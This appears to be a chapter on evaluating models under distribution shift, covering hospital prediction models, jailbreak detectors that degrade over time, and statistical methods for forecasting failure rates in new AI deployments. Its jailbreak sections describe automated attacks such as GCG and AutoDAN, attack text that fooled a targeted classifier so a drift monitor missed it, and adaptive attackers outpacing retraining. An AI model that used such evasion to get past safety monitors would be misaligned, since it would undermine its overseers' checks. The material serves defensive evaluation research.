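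*Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model*, a study of blood cultures, developed a model on data from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on data from 2024. The researchers kept the 2024 data out of every development step, including filling in missing values, tuning, calibration and choosing the threshold. They added one comparison model after looking at the 2024 results, and labelled it exploratory. Some patients from the earlier years returned to hospital in 2024, so the researchers also tested the model on new patients only. A company testing a jailbreak detector could report separate results for users and prompt templates that were not in the development data.

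### What hospital records show

Nestor and colleagues used an intensive-care database whose public version has scrambled dates to protect patients' privacy, so most earlier studies had split it at random. They obtained the true years for 21,877 stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. For one type of model predicting death, the random split gave an AUC of 0.82, while testing on future years gave an average of 0.76, with much more variation from year to year.

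Most of the drop in performance came from a change of software. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, which changed the codes for all the measurements. The code for heart rate, for example, went from 211 to 220045. That model's AUC fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. Grouping the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same input, reduced the largest fall to 0.06.

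Leaving out only 2009 would have hidden the problem, because the training data from 2010 onwards would have contained the new codes. Forward tests that ended in 2007 could not have revealed it either, because the hospital did not change its whole record system during the period they covered. Forward validation assumes that the next change will resemble past ones, instead of assuming that months are interchangeable. It cannot show that a new kind of change is coming, although staff may know this from other sources.

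Performance also declines without a change of software. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) used later records from the same hospital, all from the new system. It trained models on data from 2008–2010 and tested them on later periods up to 2017–2019. The AUC for predicting sepsis fell by 0.090, while predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator held up better. Among 100 typical patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the old model would miss about one more case than expected from its original test. Training on all data up to 2016 raised the AUC by up to 0.049, depending on the task. Several algorithms designed to find patterns that stay stable over time were no more robust than ordinary training on the same years.

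These studies used stored records, which can differ from the data a live system receives. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured the difference for a model that predicts *C. difficile* infection, a gut infection that patients catch in hospital. They ran the model live for a year at the University of Michigan without showing doctors the scores, then extracted the same year's data again from the research database. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better.

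| Year and source of data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, live | 0.767 | 0.189 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |

The total fall in AUC splits into a part due to time and a part due to the data source:

$$0.778 - 0.767 = \underbrace{(0.778 - 0.783)}_{\text{time: } -0.005} + \underbrace{(0.783 - 0.767)}_{\text{data source: } 0.016}.$$

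On stored records, the model ranked patients slightly better in the second year than in the first. Its ranking got worse only on live data, partly because the live feed handled medication histories differently and failed on ten days. Only 188 patients in the live year had the infection, and the confidence interval for the total fall runs from –0.033 to 0.056, so the fall may be due to chance. Most of the deterioration in the Brier score, however, came with time. A forward split of stored data can have the dates right and still use information that wasn't available at the time, such as vital signs that staff entered later and backdated.

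The most recent example is *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. The system had an F1 score of 0.92 for current side effects in 263 older notes, but 0.72 to 0.79 on 884 notes during three months of live use. The team attributes the fall to changes in how doctors write notes and in the mix of cases. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because the live figures also cover the severity and cause of each side effect.

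### When leaving out one period is still useful

Leave-one-period-out validation suits questions about the past. If a company lost its logs for March, the method estimates how well the company could reconstruct that month's attack rate from the other months. It also measures how much results vary by period, using the same random-effects calculation as for hospitals. Analysts can use it to choose settings before a final test on later data. Ötles and colleagues did this by treating each training year as a fold and choosing settings that worked across years.

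A fuller version tests models from each period on every other period. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested each one on all 12 years. The results fell into two blocks, before and after US hospitals adopted a new set of diagnosis codes, a pattern that a single average over the years would have hidden. The dates in that database are uncertain by up to a year, but *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* located the change more precisely. The performance of a model trained on data up to 2013 declined gradually and then dropped quickly between October and December 2015.

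If forward scores are much worse than leave-one-period-out scores when both methods use the same amount of training data, performance is probably drifting in one direction. If the scores are similar, the months may differ only at random, and scores from leaving out one month at a time are a reasonable guide to performance in the next month.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tests whether jailbreak detectors become less effective over time. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. The harmless queries are real messages to a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team checked these by hand.

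The other 3,000 are simulated. The team took 76 reusable jailbreak texts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked, and recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site. It then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half the draws favoured the texts with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. If a jailbreak lacked a harmful request, the team added one, using a different request each time.

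The detector was a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on the first month of data. Without updates, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The team then compared three ways of maintaining it, with the false positive rate fixed at 0.1%.

| Maintenance after the first month | Jailbreaks caught | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| Weekly retraining with human labels | 99.7% | 0.3% |
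| Weekly retraining with the detector's own labels | 99.7% | 0.3% |

In the last method, the current detector labels each week's new prompts, the team adds them to the training data as if the labels were correct, and the retrained detector handles the following week's prompts. This is forward validation with a growing history, and it needs no human labelling after the first month. In the malware study, by contrast, slowing the decline required labels. Labelling 709 apps raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.71, and labelling all 71,988 raised it to 0.82.

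Self-labelling works only if the detector still recognises most new jailbreaks when they appear. If it mistakes a new kind for a harmless prompt, it trains on its own error. Piet and colleagues found several conditions under which it worked less well:

- With only one week of initial human labels, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, against 99.8% with human labels every week.
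- With one week of initial labels and monthly retraining, it caught 95.6%, almost the same as with no retraining at all.
- When the team retrained it each week on only the half of the data about which it was least certain, it caught 97.8% at a 1% false positive rate, slightly less than the detector that never retrained.

The team also tested two kinds of attack that were absent from the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN, which automatically search for text that breaks a model's safeguards. Among prompts that produced harmful replies, the self-trained detector caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. A second method, which the team calls active monitoring, takes a prompt that has drawn a harmful reply, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and checks how many of these also get harmful answers. It caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN ones, but it missed more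 of the ordinary jailbreaks than the self-trained detector did.

The low miss rates were measured on a rather repetitive stream of attacks. Most of the 3,900 jailbreaks reuse one of 76 texts with a different request attached, so there are far fewer new attacks than prompts. The jailbreaks and the harmless queries cover the same dates, as the second malware condition requires, but they come from different websites, which may give the detector a shortcut for telling them apart.

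The share of attacks also matters to anyone who reviews the flags. Jailbreaks make up about one in six prompts in the dataset, so nearly every flag is correct. If they made up one in 1,000, a million prompts would contain 1,000 jailbreaks. With the same miss rate and false positive rate, the detector would catch 997 of them and also flag 999 harmless prompts, so about half of its flags would be false alarms.

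Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. The slow drift in their data comes from people sharing and upvoting prompts that worked against chatbots. An attacker who could test prompts against the detector itself might change tactics much faster than weekly retraining could follow.

### Noticing a change after release

Newer work tries to detect a shift as it happens. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks a safety classifier's scores and raises an alarm when their pattern changes. When the researchers switched a stream of prompts to real jailbreaks at a known point, the monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 runs, after about 33 steps on average. They state that this experiment did not test a shift that occurred naturally over time.

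A second experiment in the same paper shows how such a monitor can fail. The attack text was designed to fool one classifier, which gave most of the attacks scores of about 0.01, the same as for safe prompts, so the monitor had nothing to detect. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that the attack had not targeted, gave the same text an average score of 0.78, against 0.05 for safe prompts. With Llama Guard's scores, the monitor still raised an alarm in only 14 of 40 runs, all of which reused the same 22 examples.

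*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) cites the 2023 jailbreak data as evidence that detectors degrade over time. Its method uses a model's internal activations, instead of a classifier's scores, to signal when the mix of incoming attacks has changed enough for staff to investigate, add the new source to the training data or recalibrate the detector. The method doesn't judge whether any single prompt is a jailbreak.

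## What to hold out when the AI model itself is not retrained

Piet and colleagues could retrain their jailbreak detector every week because it was a small model. Training a leading language model costs far too much to repeat for every customer, language or dataset that an analyst wants to leave out. The analyst therefore uses the same finished model in every round of the test, and its developer may already have trained it on text like the held-out group's. The second of the four assumptions, that the analyst fitted and tuned everything without data from the held-out group, can then apply only to what the analyst builds around the model.

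### What the analyst can still refit

| Part | What the analyst refits on the other groups | What the held-out group tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The classifier itself | Whether it catches attacks from a new source |
| Threshold | The cut-off score | Whether the false positive rate stays the same at a new customer |
| Safety fine-tune | Extra training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests | Whether the refusals carry over, for example to a new language |
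| Score-to-rate mapping | An equation that turns a test score into a forecast of the failure rate in use | Whether the forecast is right for a new product or release |

A held-out result is evidence only about the part of the system that the analyst refitted. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests in five languages, then tests it in a sixth. Pretraining probably included a lot of text in the sixth language. A good result therefore shows that the refusals carry over to a language that was common in the pretraining data, and it may not hold for a language that was rare there.

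The threshold needs testing on a held-out group even when the detector never changes. A security firm's harmless documents discuss attacks, so a detector may give them high scores. An analyst might choose a threshold that flags 1% of harmless text at three other customers, then find that it flags 15% at the held-out firm. If the analyst instead chooses the threshold to flag 1% of harmless text across all four customers, the overall rate will be 1% by construction and won't show what might happen at a fifth.

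A poor result raises the question of whether to collect data from the new group and refit. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, propose a ratio for this, which they call transfer deterioration:

$$\frac{\text{error in the new group after fitting on other groups}}{\text{error in the new group after fitting on the new group itself}}$$

A detector might misclassify 6% of a customer's prompts when trained on other customers' prompts and 2% when trained on that customer's own, a ratio of 3. The lower error is measured on the same data used for training, so it is somewhat too low, and the ratio exaggerates the benefit of local data.

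### When the analyst refits nothing

Often there is nothing to refit. A company runs a finished model on prompts from $K$ customers, records a failure rate $r_k$ for each, and uses the average as its forecast for the next customer. Let $\bar r$ be the average over all $K$ customers. The average without customer $k$ is

$$\bar r_{-k} = \frac{K\bar r - r_k}{K-1},$$

so the error of the forecast for customer $k$ is

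$$r_k - \bar r_{-k} = \frac{(K-1)\,r_k - K\bar r + r_k}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(r_k - \bar r).$$

Each held-out error is the customer's deviation from the overall mean multiplied by a constant, which is 1.2 for six groups and about 1.05 for 20. Leaving out one group at a time therefore gives no information beyond the $K$ failure rates. It can't expose overfitting, because the analyst hasn't fitted anything. The average squared error is $\frac{K}{K-1}s^2$, where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the $K$ rates, so the procedure measures only how much the groups differ.

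If the company pools all its prompts, so that customers with more prompts count for more, the constant becomes $N/(N-n_k)$, where $n_k$ is the number of prompts from customer $k$ and $N$ is the total. The constant is 2 for a customer that supplied half the prompts, because including those prompts moved the overall rate halfway towards that customer's own rate.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports measurements for six models that it left unchanged. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work, for example by adding tools or splitting a task into several calls to the model. In the study's map-reduce scaffold, the model breaks a question into parts, answers each in a separate call and then combines the answers. The table shows how many percentage points each model's share of safe answers rose or fell under map-reduce, and how well the average change in the other five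 models predicts that change.

| Model | Change under map-reduce | Average of the other five | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | –15.1 | –5.4 | –9.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | –6.9 | –7.0 | +0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | –8.6 | +9.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | –6.1 | –7.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | –15.5 | –5.3 | –10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | –8.5 | +9.3 |

Each error is 1.2 times the model's distance from the six-model average of –7.0. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 7.9 points, larger than the average effect. Gemini's figure covers only three of the four benchmarks, so it isn't fully comparable. Pooling all responses, Gringras estimates a drop of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). That interval comes from resampling the benchmark questions while keeping the same six models, so it isn't a range for the effect on a seventh model.

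Some of the spread between groups is chance. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates and group $k$ has $n_k$ independent prompts, the expected value of $s^2$ is approximately

$$\tau^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k}.$$

In Gaikwad's test, the five languages other than English had failure rates between 6.7% and 10.7%. With 75 prompts per language and a true rate of 9%, the standard error is 3.3 points, so chance alone could explain the differences among those five. Chance is a much less likely explanation for English's rate of 0%, compared with the 9.3% predicted from the average of the other languages.

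Leaving groups out is more informative when the forecast is more than an average. Suppose the analyst predicts the failure rate in use from a test score with a straight line. The error for a held-out group is then its distance from the line fitted to all the groups, divided by $1-h_k$. Here $h_k$, the leverage, is the weight of the group's own result in its own forecast. For a plain average, $h_k = 1/K$, which gives the constant above. For a line, a group with an unusual test score can have a leverage of 0.8, which makes its held-out error five times its distance from the fitted line. A line can therefore fit a few model releases closely and still predict the next release badly.

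### Hidden contact with the held-out group

The derivation assumes that the $K$ failure rates are unbiased. They may not be if the model, the grader or the test suite has been exposed to some groups but not others.

A model whose pretraining text included a public benchmark may do well on it from memory. Holding out each of several public datasets in turn will not expose this. If the model has seen all of them, its failure rates may be low on every one, and each will predict the others well, but the predicted failure rate for a customer's private documents will be too low. Gringras used only public benchmarks, so holding one out could not show whether memory had raised the scores. A better check is to write new questions of the same kind, keep them private and compare the model's scores on them with its scores on the public benchmark.

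A grader can also be adjusted to fit a group's responses. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it gives a final answer, so Gringras had the scoring program take the last valid answer in each response instead of the first. This raised Llama 4's score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, from 76.7% to 93.0% in one condition and made little difference to the other models. The rule is sensible, but holding out Llama 4 no longer tests how well the grader handles an unfamiliar style. If a seventh model gave its answer first and then discussed the alternatives, the rule might record the wrong letter.

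Another scoring program in the same project counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. This error made two agent frameworks appear 48 points apart on a test of factual knowledge, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15. Gringras found the bug by reading raw responses. A planned check that repeated the analysis under many different settings had missed it.

Test suites often grow in response to incidents. Suppose a bank reports that an AI agent revealed account numbers, and the company adds 50 prompts about account numbers to its suite. If an analyst later holds out the bank's logs and finds that the suite predicts the bank's failure rate well, that doesn't show how well the suite would predict failure rates for customers whose problems nobody has reported yet. A fairer test would use only the prompts that existed before the bank's data arrived, just as a forward test uses only data from earlier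 months.

Even careful studies have trouble keeping groups separate. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main model Gringras used to build the evaluation software and also one of the six models tested. The drop under map-reduce is still 5.6 points without Opus, compared with 7.3 with it. The finding therefore doesn't depend on Opus, but this check can't show whether Opus's own scores are fair. Gringras also planned a follow-up experiment with questions that were not in the main study, but all 600 were in it. The paper reports those results as purely descriptive.

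### What counts as a group

The test measures different things depending on whether the groups are customers, products, languages, tool setups or datasets, as Andrews and colleagues point out. In their example, the data come from several papers, each with experiments at several sites. Holding out one site at a time tests generalization to further sites, some of them from papers already in the data, while holding out one paper at a time tests generalization to a new paper with its own sites.

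The choice of what to hold out can change a safety forecast greatly. Suppose a company has three AI products with four customers each. The average failure rate is 1% for the chatbot, 2% for the coding assistant and 6% for the document reader, and each customer's rate is within half a percentage point of its product's average. If the analyst holds out any one customer and forecasts its rate from the same product's other customers, the error is less than one percentage point. If the analyst instead holds out the whole document reader and forecasts from the other two products, the forecast is 1.5%, while the true rate is 6%. The smaller error is relevant to signing a fifth customer for an existing product, and the larger one is relevant to launching a fourth product.

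Andrews and colleagues also show that what differs between the groups matters. They used data from 44 groups of people who had put a cash value on lotteries, and tested how well several methods predicted the values in a group left out of the fitting. Flexible machine-learning methods predicted slightly better than economic models on new data from the same group but less reliably on new groups. They divided each method's error on a new group by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve by fitting that group directly. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for an economic model called cumulative prospect theory, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees.

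When they kept only groups that had seen the same lotteries, the difference between the methods almost disappeared. The machine-learning methods struggled much more with new lotteries than with new people. A company can make a corresponding mistake by running the same 500 prompts through every customer's setup, because this tests the model on different setups but not on the different things customers ask.

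Thirty of the 44 groups came from a single paper, so the number of groups can exaggerate how varied they are. Andrews and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the 14 papers as one group and got similar results. An AI company with 44 customers, 30 of whom use the same product through the same reseller, could run the same check by treating those 30 as one group.

Real groups usually differ in several ways at once. A new customer may bring another language, longer documents and unfamiliar tools, and a single failure rate can't show which of these contributed to the failures. In *Bridging the Generalisation Gap*, Segal, Fieggen and colleagues (2025) address this problem in medicine by using artificial patient data, which lets them vary one difference between hospitals at a time. Gringras does something similar with real models, asking them the same questions in different setups.

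That study tested every combination of six models, four configurations and four benchmarks. The configurations were answering directly, working in a loop with simple tools (a scaffold called ReAct), answering with a second copy of the model as critic, and map-reduce. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user to please them) and whether the model refuses the right requests. It collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after exclusions. The table shows how much of the variation in safe and unsafe answers each factor explains.

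| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model and benchmark in combination | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold and benchmark in combination | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model and scaffold in combination | 0.5% |
| Everything else, mainly differences between single answers | 77.6% |

The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because some combinations have missing data. The "in combination" rows show how much the effect of one factor depends on the other.

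The benchmark explains most of the variation that the study could assign to a factor, but holding out one benchmark at a time would violate the first of the four assumptions because the benchmarks don't measure the same thing. When the models answered directly, they gave safe answers 83.5% of the time on the truthfulness benchmark, where "safe" means factually correct, and 33.8% of the time on the sycophancy benchmark, where it means resisting the user's opinion. A bad forecast for the sycophancy benchmark from the other three would reflect these different definitions more than any difference between deployments.

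The form of the question also affects the score. In a smaller experiment with 220 matched pairs of questions, Gringras removed the multiple-choice options and asked for a free answer. The score for resisting sycophancy rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and the score on social bias from 94.3% to 99.2%. Part of the difference may come from the marking, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the free ones. The form of the question also helps to explain the effect of map-reduce, because the separate calls hardly ever included the answer options. Part of the measured loss of safety may therefore come from a change in the test.

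Scaffolds matter despite their 0.5% share, because opposite effects cancel out in an average. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. DeepSeek's truthfulness score varied by 47.5 points between scaffolds. For a company that deploys agents, the natural group to hold out is one combination of model, setup and kind of task, and Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately.

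Gringras also estimates whether a model's overall safety score would generalize to other benchmarks and scaffolds. Based on the five models with complete data, the estimated reliability coefficient is 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Four benchmarks and five models are too few to tell whether an overall score is nearly worthless or very good for comparing models.

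### How different the held-out group should be

Environmental scientists have argued for years about how far apart training data and test data should be. An ecologist measures the forest at a few hundred places, fits a model to satellite and climate data, and uses the model to map a whole region. Nearby places tend to be alike, and if the measurements are clustered, a random split puts close neighbours of every test point into the training data, much as it puts malware from the same family into both sets.

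Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommend holding out whole blocks of data, such as a region, a period or a group of related species. In their simulations and case studies, random splits underestimated prediction error, and holding out blocks gave estimates closer to the true error. They also warn that a block may contain all the data from one type of climate. The model then has to predict conditions absent from its training data, and the test overestimates the error it would make when mapping areas with familiar conditions.

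Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that this is reason enough not to use blocks to judge a map. They took an existing map of forest biomass for a large part of the Amazon basin and treated it as the truth, so they could calculate the real error of any model. They drew 500 points, fitted a model, estimated its error by several methods, and repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the points. Random splits estimated the error almost correctly when the points were spread over the whole area, but underestimated it when they were clustered. The two spatial methods, which kept test points far from training points, overestimated the error in every case.

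Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, reran this experiment with two more sampling patterns. They argue that both sides had overlooked where the model would be used. The distance from a held-out point to the training data should resemble the distance from a real prediction to the training data. Their procedure has three steps:

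1. For every place on the map, measure the distance to the nearest training point.
2. For a proposed split, measure the distance from each held-out point to the nearest point still in training.
3. Choose the split for which the two sets of distances are most alike.

*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an earlier version of the idea, which holds out one point at a time and drops some of its neighbours from the training data until the distances match.

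| Where the training points are | Random splits | Blocks | Matched splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the whole map | About right | Too pessimistic | About right |
| In clusters on the map | Too optimistic | Often too pessimistic | About right |
| Entirely outside the mapped area | Too optimistic | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |

The table combines the results of the two experiments. The last row, which is the most important for AI safety, covers the case where the new region is further from the training data than any part of the training data is from the rest. No split can imitate the real task in that case. Linnenbrink and colleagues advise limiting the predictions and the claimed accuracy to places that resemble those used for training and testing.

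An analyst can measure the distance between two deployments of an AI system by comparing their language, document types, tools and dates, or by using software that measures how similar their texts are. If a company that sells to hospitals wants to expand to other hospitals, holding out one hospital is about the right test. That test is too easy if the company wants to expand to banks, and holding out all the hospitals and forecasting their results from schools and law firms may come closer. Deployments with similar wording may still fail differently, so the analyst should first check, on groups with known results, that forecasts get worse as the chosen measure of distance increases.

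In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on models that predict whether cancer will return after liver surgery. They used data from patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. The more two hospitals' patients differed, the worse a model from one was calibrated at the other. The rank correlation was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. A good result at one outside hospital may therefore mean only that its patients were similar to those at the model's original hospital.

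The correlations probably make distance look more useful than it would be in practice. The distance measure includes how often the cancer returned, and a difference in that rate almost automatically produces poor calibration. A company doesn't know a new deployment's failure rate in advance, so it would have to measure distance without it.

**Weighting the held-out cases.** An analyst can also keep the split and change how much each held-out case counts. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, estimate the error in deployment as

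$$\hat R = \sum_i w_i L_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where $L_i$ is the error on held-out case $i$. They choose the weights $w_i$ so that the weighted cases match the target area in features such as climate and distance from the training data. This suits a finished AI model well, because it requires no retraining.

Suppose a company has 1,000 held-out prompts. Of these, 800 are short chats with a failure rate of 1%, and 200 are long documents with a failure rate of 6%, so the overall rate is 2%. A new customer expects 30% chats and 70% documents. To match that mix, each chat gets a weight of 0.375 and each document a weight of 3.5, which gives a forecast failure rate of 4.5%. The weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the weighted sample carries only about as much information as 390 equally weighted prompts, by the usual formula $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$.

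In the simulations by Brenning and Suesse, weighting removed most or all of the bias as long as the held-out cases covered everything in the target area. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of case that is missing from the held-out set. If the new customer also sends spreadsheets and none of the 1,000 prompts contains one, the 4.5% forecast does not account for them. Weighting can also lower the estimated error. For a map of air pollution in Germany, ordinary cross-validation overestimated the error because the measuring stations did not represent the country evenly.

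Weighting requires choosing a target, and *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. The researchers used records of 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals to predict death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure. They held out each hospital in turn and refitted the model on the other four. In four of the five cases, the model did worse on the held-out hospital than on new patients from the hospitals used to fit it.

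The researchers first supposed that doctors would use the model only at the four original hospitals. Under that assumption, the outside patients serve as a second test, so the researchers weighted them to resemble the original patients. The gap shrank or vanished for three hospitals but remained for Hospital 5. Weighting can adjust only for recorded characteristics, so the remaining gap could be due to differences in care or unrecorded risks, or to a fault in the model.

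The researchers then considered the case where doctors use the model at the held-out hospital. The test should then keep that hospital's own mix of patients, because using weights to remove its effect would hide the problem. So they separated patients who resembled the original ones from those who did not. To do this, they used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct patient records and makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. The model's predictions were markedly worse for the unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals.

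Part of this difference may come from using the Brier score. For a rare outcome such as death, the score is higher in a group with more deaths even if every predicted risk is correct, and unfamiliar patients may be sicker. An AI company that compares failures on familiar and unfamiliar prompts should likewise check whether the unfamiliar ones are harder for any model.

Wadoux and colleagues prefer to check a map's accuracy at randomly chosen places, which avoids the question of distance. In their experiment, this gave an unbiased estimate however the training points were arranged. A company can do the same by running a pilot with a new customer and grading a random sample of the conversations. This requires no assumption about how similar the customer is to earlier ones, but like any monitoring, it starts only after release.

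## Exchangeable groups and what they guarantee

A pilot with a new customer requires no assumption about earlier customers, but a company usually wants a forecast before the pilot begins. That forecast depends on the third of the four assumptions, that the next deployment is exchangeable with those already observed. If it is, fairly simple mathematics gives firm guarantees about it before anyone has measured it. These guarantees are weaker than one might expect from a dozen good measurements, and refitting the model can weaken them further.

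Suppose a company has put one finished model into twelve deployments and checked a million replies from each. The failure rates per 10,000 replies, in ascending order, are 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 18 and 30. With so many replies, sampling noise is small enough to ignore. The company wants to know what failure rate to expect in a thirteenth deployment.

### What exchangeability means

Let $Z_k$ stand for all the data from deployment $k$. The twelve old deployments and the new one are exchangeable if

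$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_{13}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(13)})$$

for every reordering $\sigma$, where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same probability distribution as". It follows that, before anyone measures anything, the new deployment is as likely as any other to have the highest failure rate, or the second highest, or the lowest.

Random selection makes groups exchangeable. If the company has 200 customers, draws thirteen at random and measures twelve, the thirteen are exchangeable however much the 200 differ. Exchangeable groups therefore need not be alike, and in the example the worst deployment fails 7.5 times as often as the best. They need not be independent either. If the company's worst customer is among the twelve, it can't also be the thirteenth.

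Exchangeability fails if the customers signed up in the order listed above, because each new deployment was then at least as bad as the one before. A random order would produce such a run about once in 240 million times. In that case, later customers may be giving the model harder tasks, and the thirteenth will probably have a rate above 30. The usual formulas would not detect this trend because they ignore the order of the twelve numbers.

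Andrews and colleagues describe two other ways in which exchangeability fails. Researchers may run experiments at sites where they expect a large effect, which makes those sites different from the next one. Policy changes also break exchangeability, because data from before and after a change are not interchangeable. An analyst who has seen several such changes can sometimes get around this by treating each before-and-after pair as one group, because the pairs may be exchangeable even though the two periods within a pair are not.

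Individual prompts may not be exchangeable even when the groups they come from are. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, give the example of a study that samples classrooms and then several children from each. Children in the same class tend to resemble each other, so a child from a new class is not interchangeable with the children in the study, even if the classes are interchangeable. Lee and colleagues therefore use a weaker assumption called hierarchical exchangeability, under which the groups are exchangeable with one another and so are the observations within each group.

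An analyst who ignores the difference will be far too confident. The company's twelve million replies contain 12,900 failures, or 10.75 per 10,000. If all the replies were exchangeable, the 95% confidence interval would be 10.6 to 10.9 per 10,000. None of the twelve deployments has a rate in that range.

Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) show the same error with real medical data in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*. They used gene activity in the blood of 936 patients to predict deaths from sepsis, and held out each of four studies in turn. Their method lists death, survival or both as possible outcomes for each patient. They calibrated it on individual patients so that the list would include the true outcome 90% of the time. In the held-out studies, the lists from a model that used 7,660 genes included the true outcome only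 56.4% of the time. When they calibrated on patients from the held-out study itself, the figure returned to about 90%, so the shortfall came from differences between studies.

A second model, which used 50 summary scores instead of single genes, reached 91.0% in the held-out studies, even though its AUC was only 0.563, little better than chance. A prediction that names both outcomes always counts as correct, and Shukla and colleagues report that models of this kind often named both.

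Which group the next case comes from also matters. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) distinguishes predicting an observation from a new group from predicting another observation from a group already in the data. Data from a known group can be enough to predict another observation from that group. The company can use a million replies from its seventh deployment to forecast next week's failures there, if conditions stay the same. To forecast failures in a thirteenth deployment, it has in effect twelve observations, one for each existing deployment.

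### A confidence interval and a prediction interval

Failure rates can't be negative, and a few high values stretch their distribution upwards, so it helps to work with logarithms. On the ordinary scale, a 95% prediction interval for the thirteenth deployment would run from –5.9 to 27.4, which includes impossible negative rates and leaves out a rate the company has already seen.

Let $y_k = \ln r_k$, where $r_k$ is the failure rate in deployment $k$. The twelve logarithms have mean $\bar y = 2.210$, or a typical rate of $e^{2.210} = 9.1$, and standard deviation $s = 0.574$. A 95% interval from $K = 12$ values uses the multiplier $t = 2.201$, from the $t$ distribution with 11 degrees of freedom.

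The confidence interval for the typical rate is

$$\bar y \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}} = 2.210 \pm 2.201 \times 0.1657 = 1.845 \text{ to } 2.575,$$

or 6.3 to 13.1 failures per 10,000 replies. The prediction interval for a thirteenth deployment is

$$\bar y \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{K}} = 2.210 \pm 2.201 \times 0.5976 = 0.895 \text{ to } 3.525,$$

or 2.4 to 34. Under the square root, the 1 represents the new deployment's own distance from the mean, and $1/K$ represents uncertainty about where the mean lies. Measuring more deployments shrinks only $1/K$. With 1,200 deployments and the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would narrow to between 8.8 and 9.4, but the prediction interval would still run from 3.0 to 28.

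When a company publishes "6.3 to 13.1" as its expected failure rate, that range describes the average across its deployments, and seven of the twelve fall outside it.

When sampling noise matters, medical statisticians use a more general formula together with the random-effects pooling that they apply to hospitals:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{K-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}.$$

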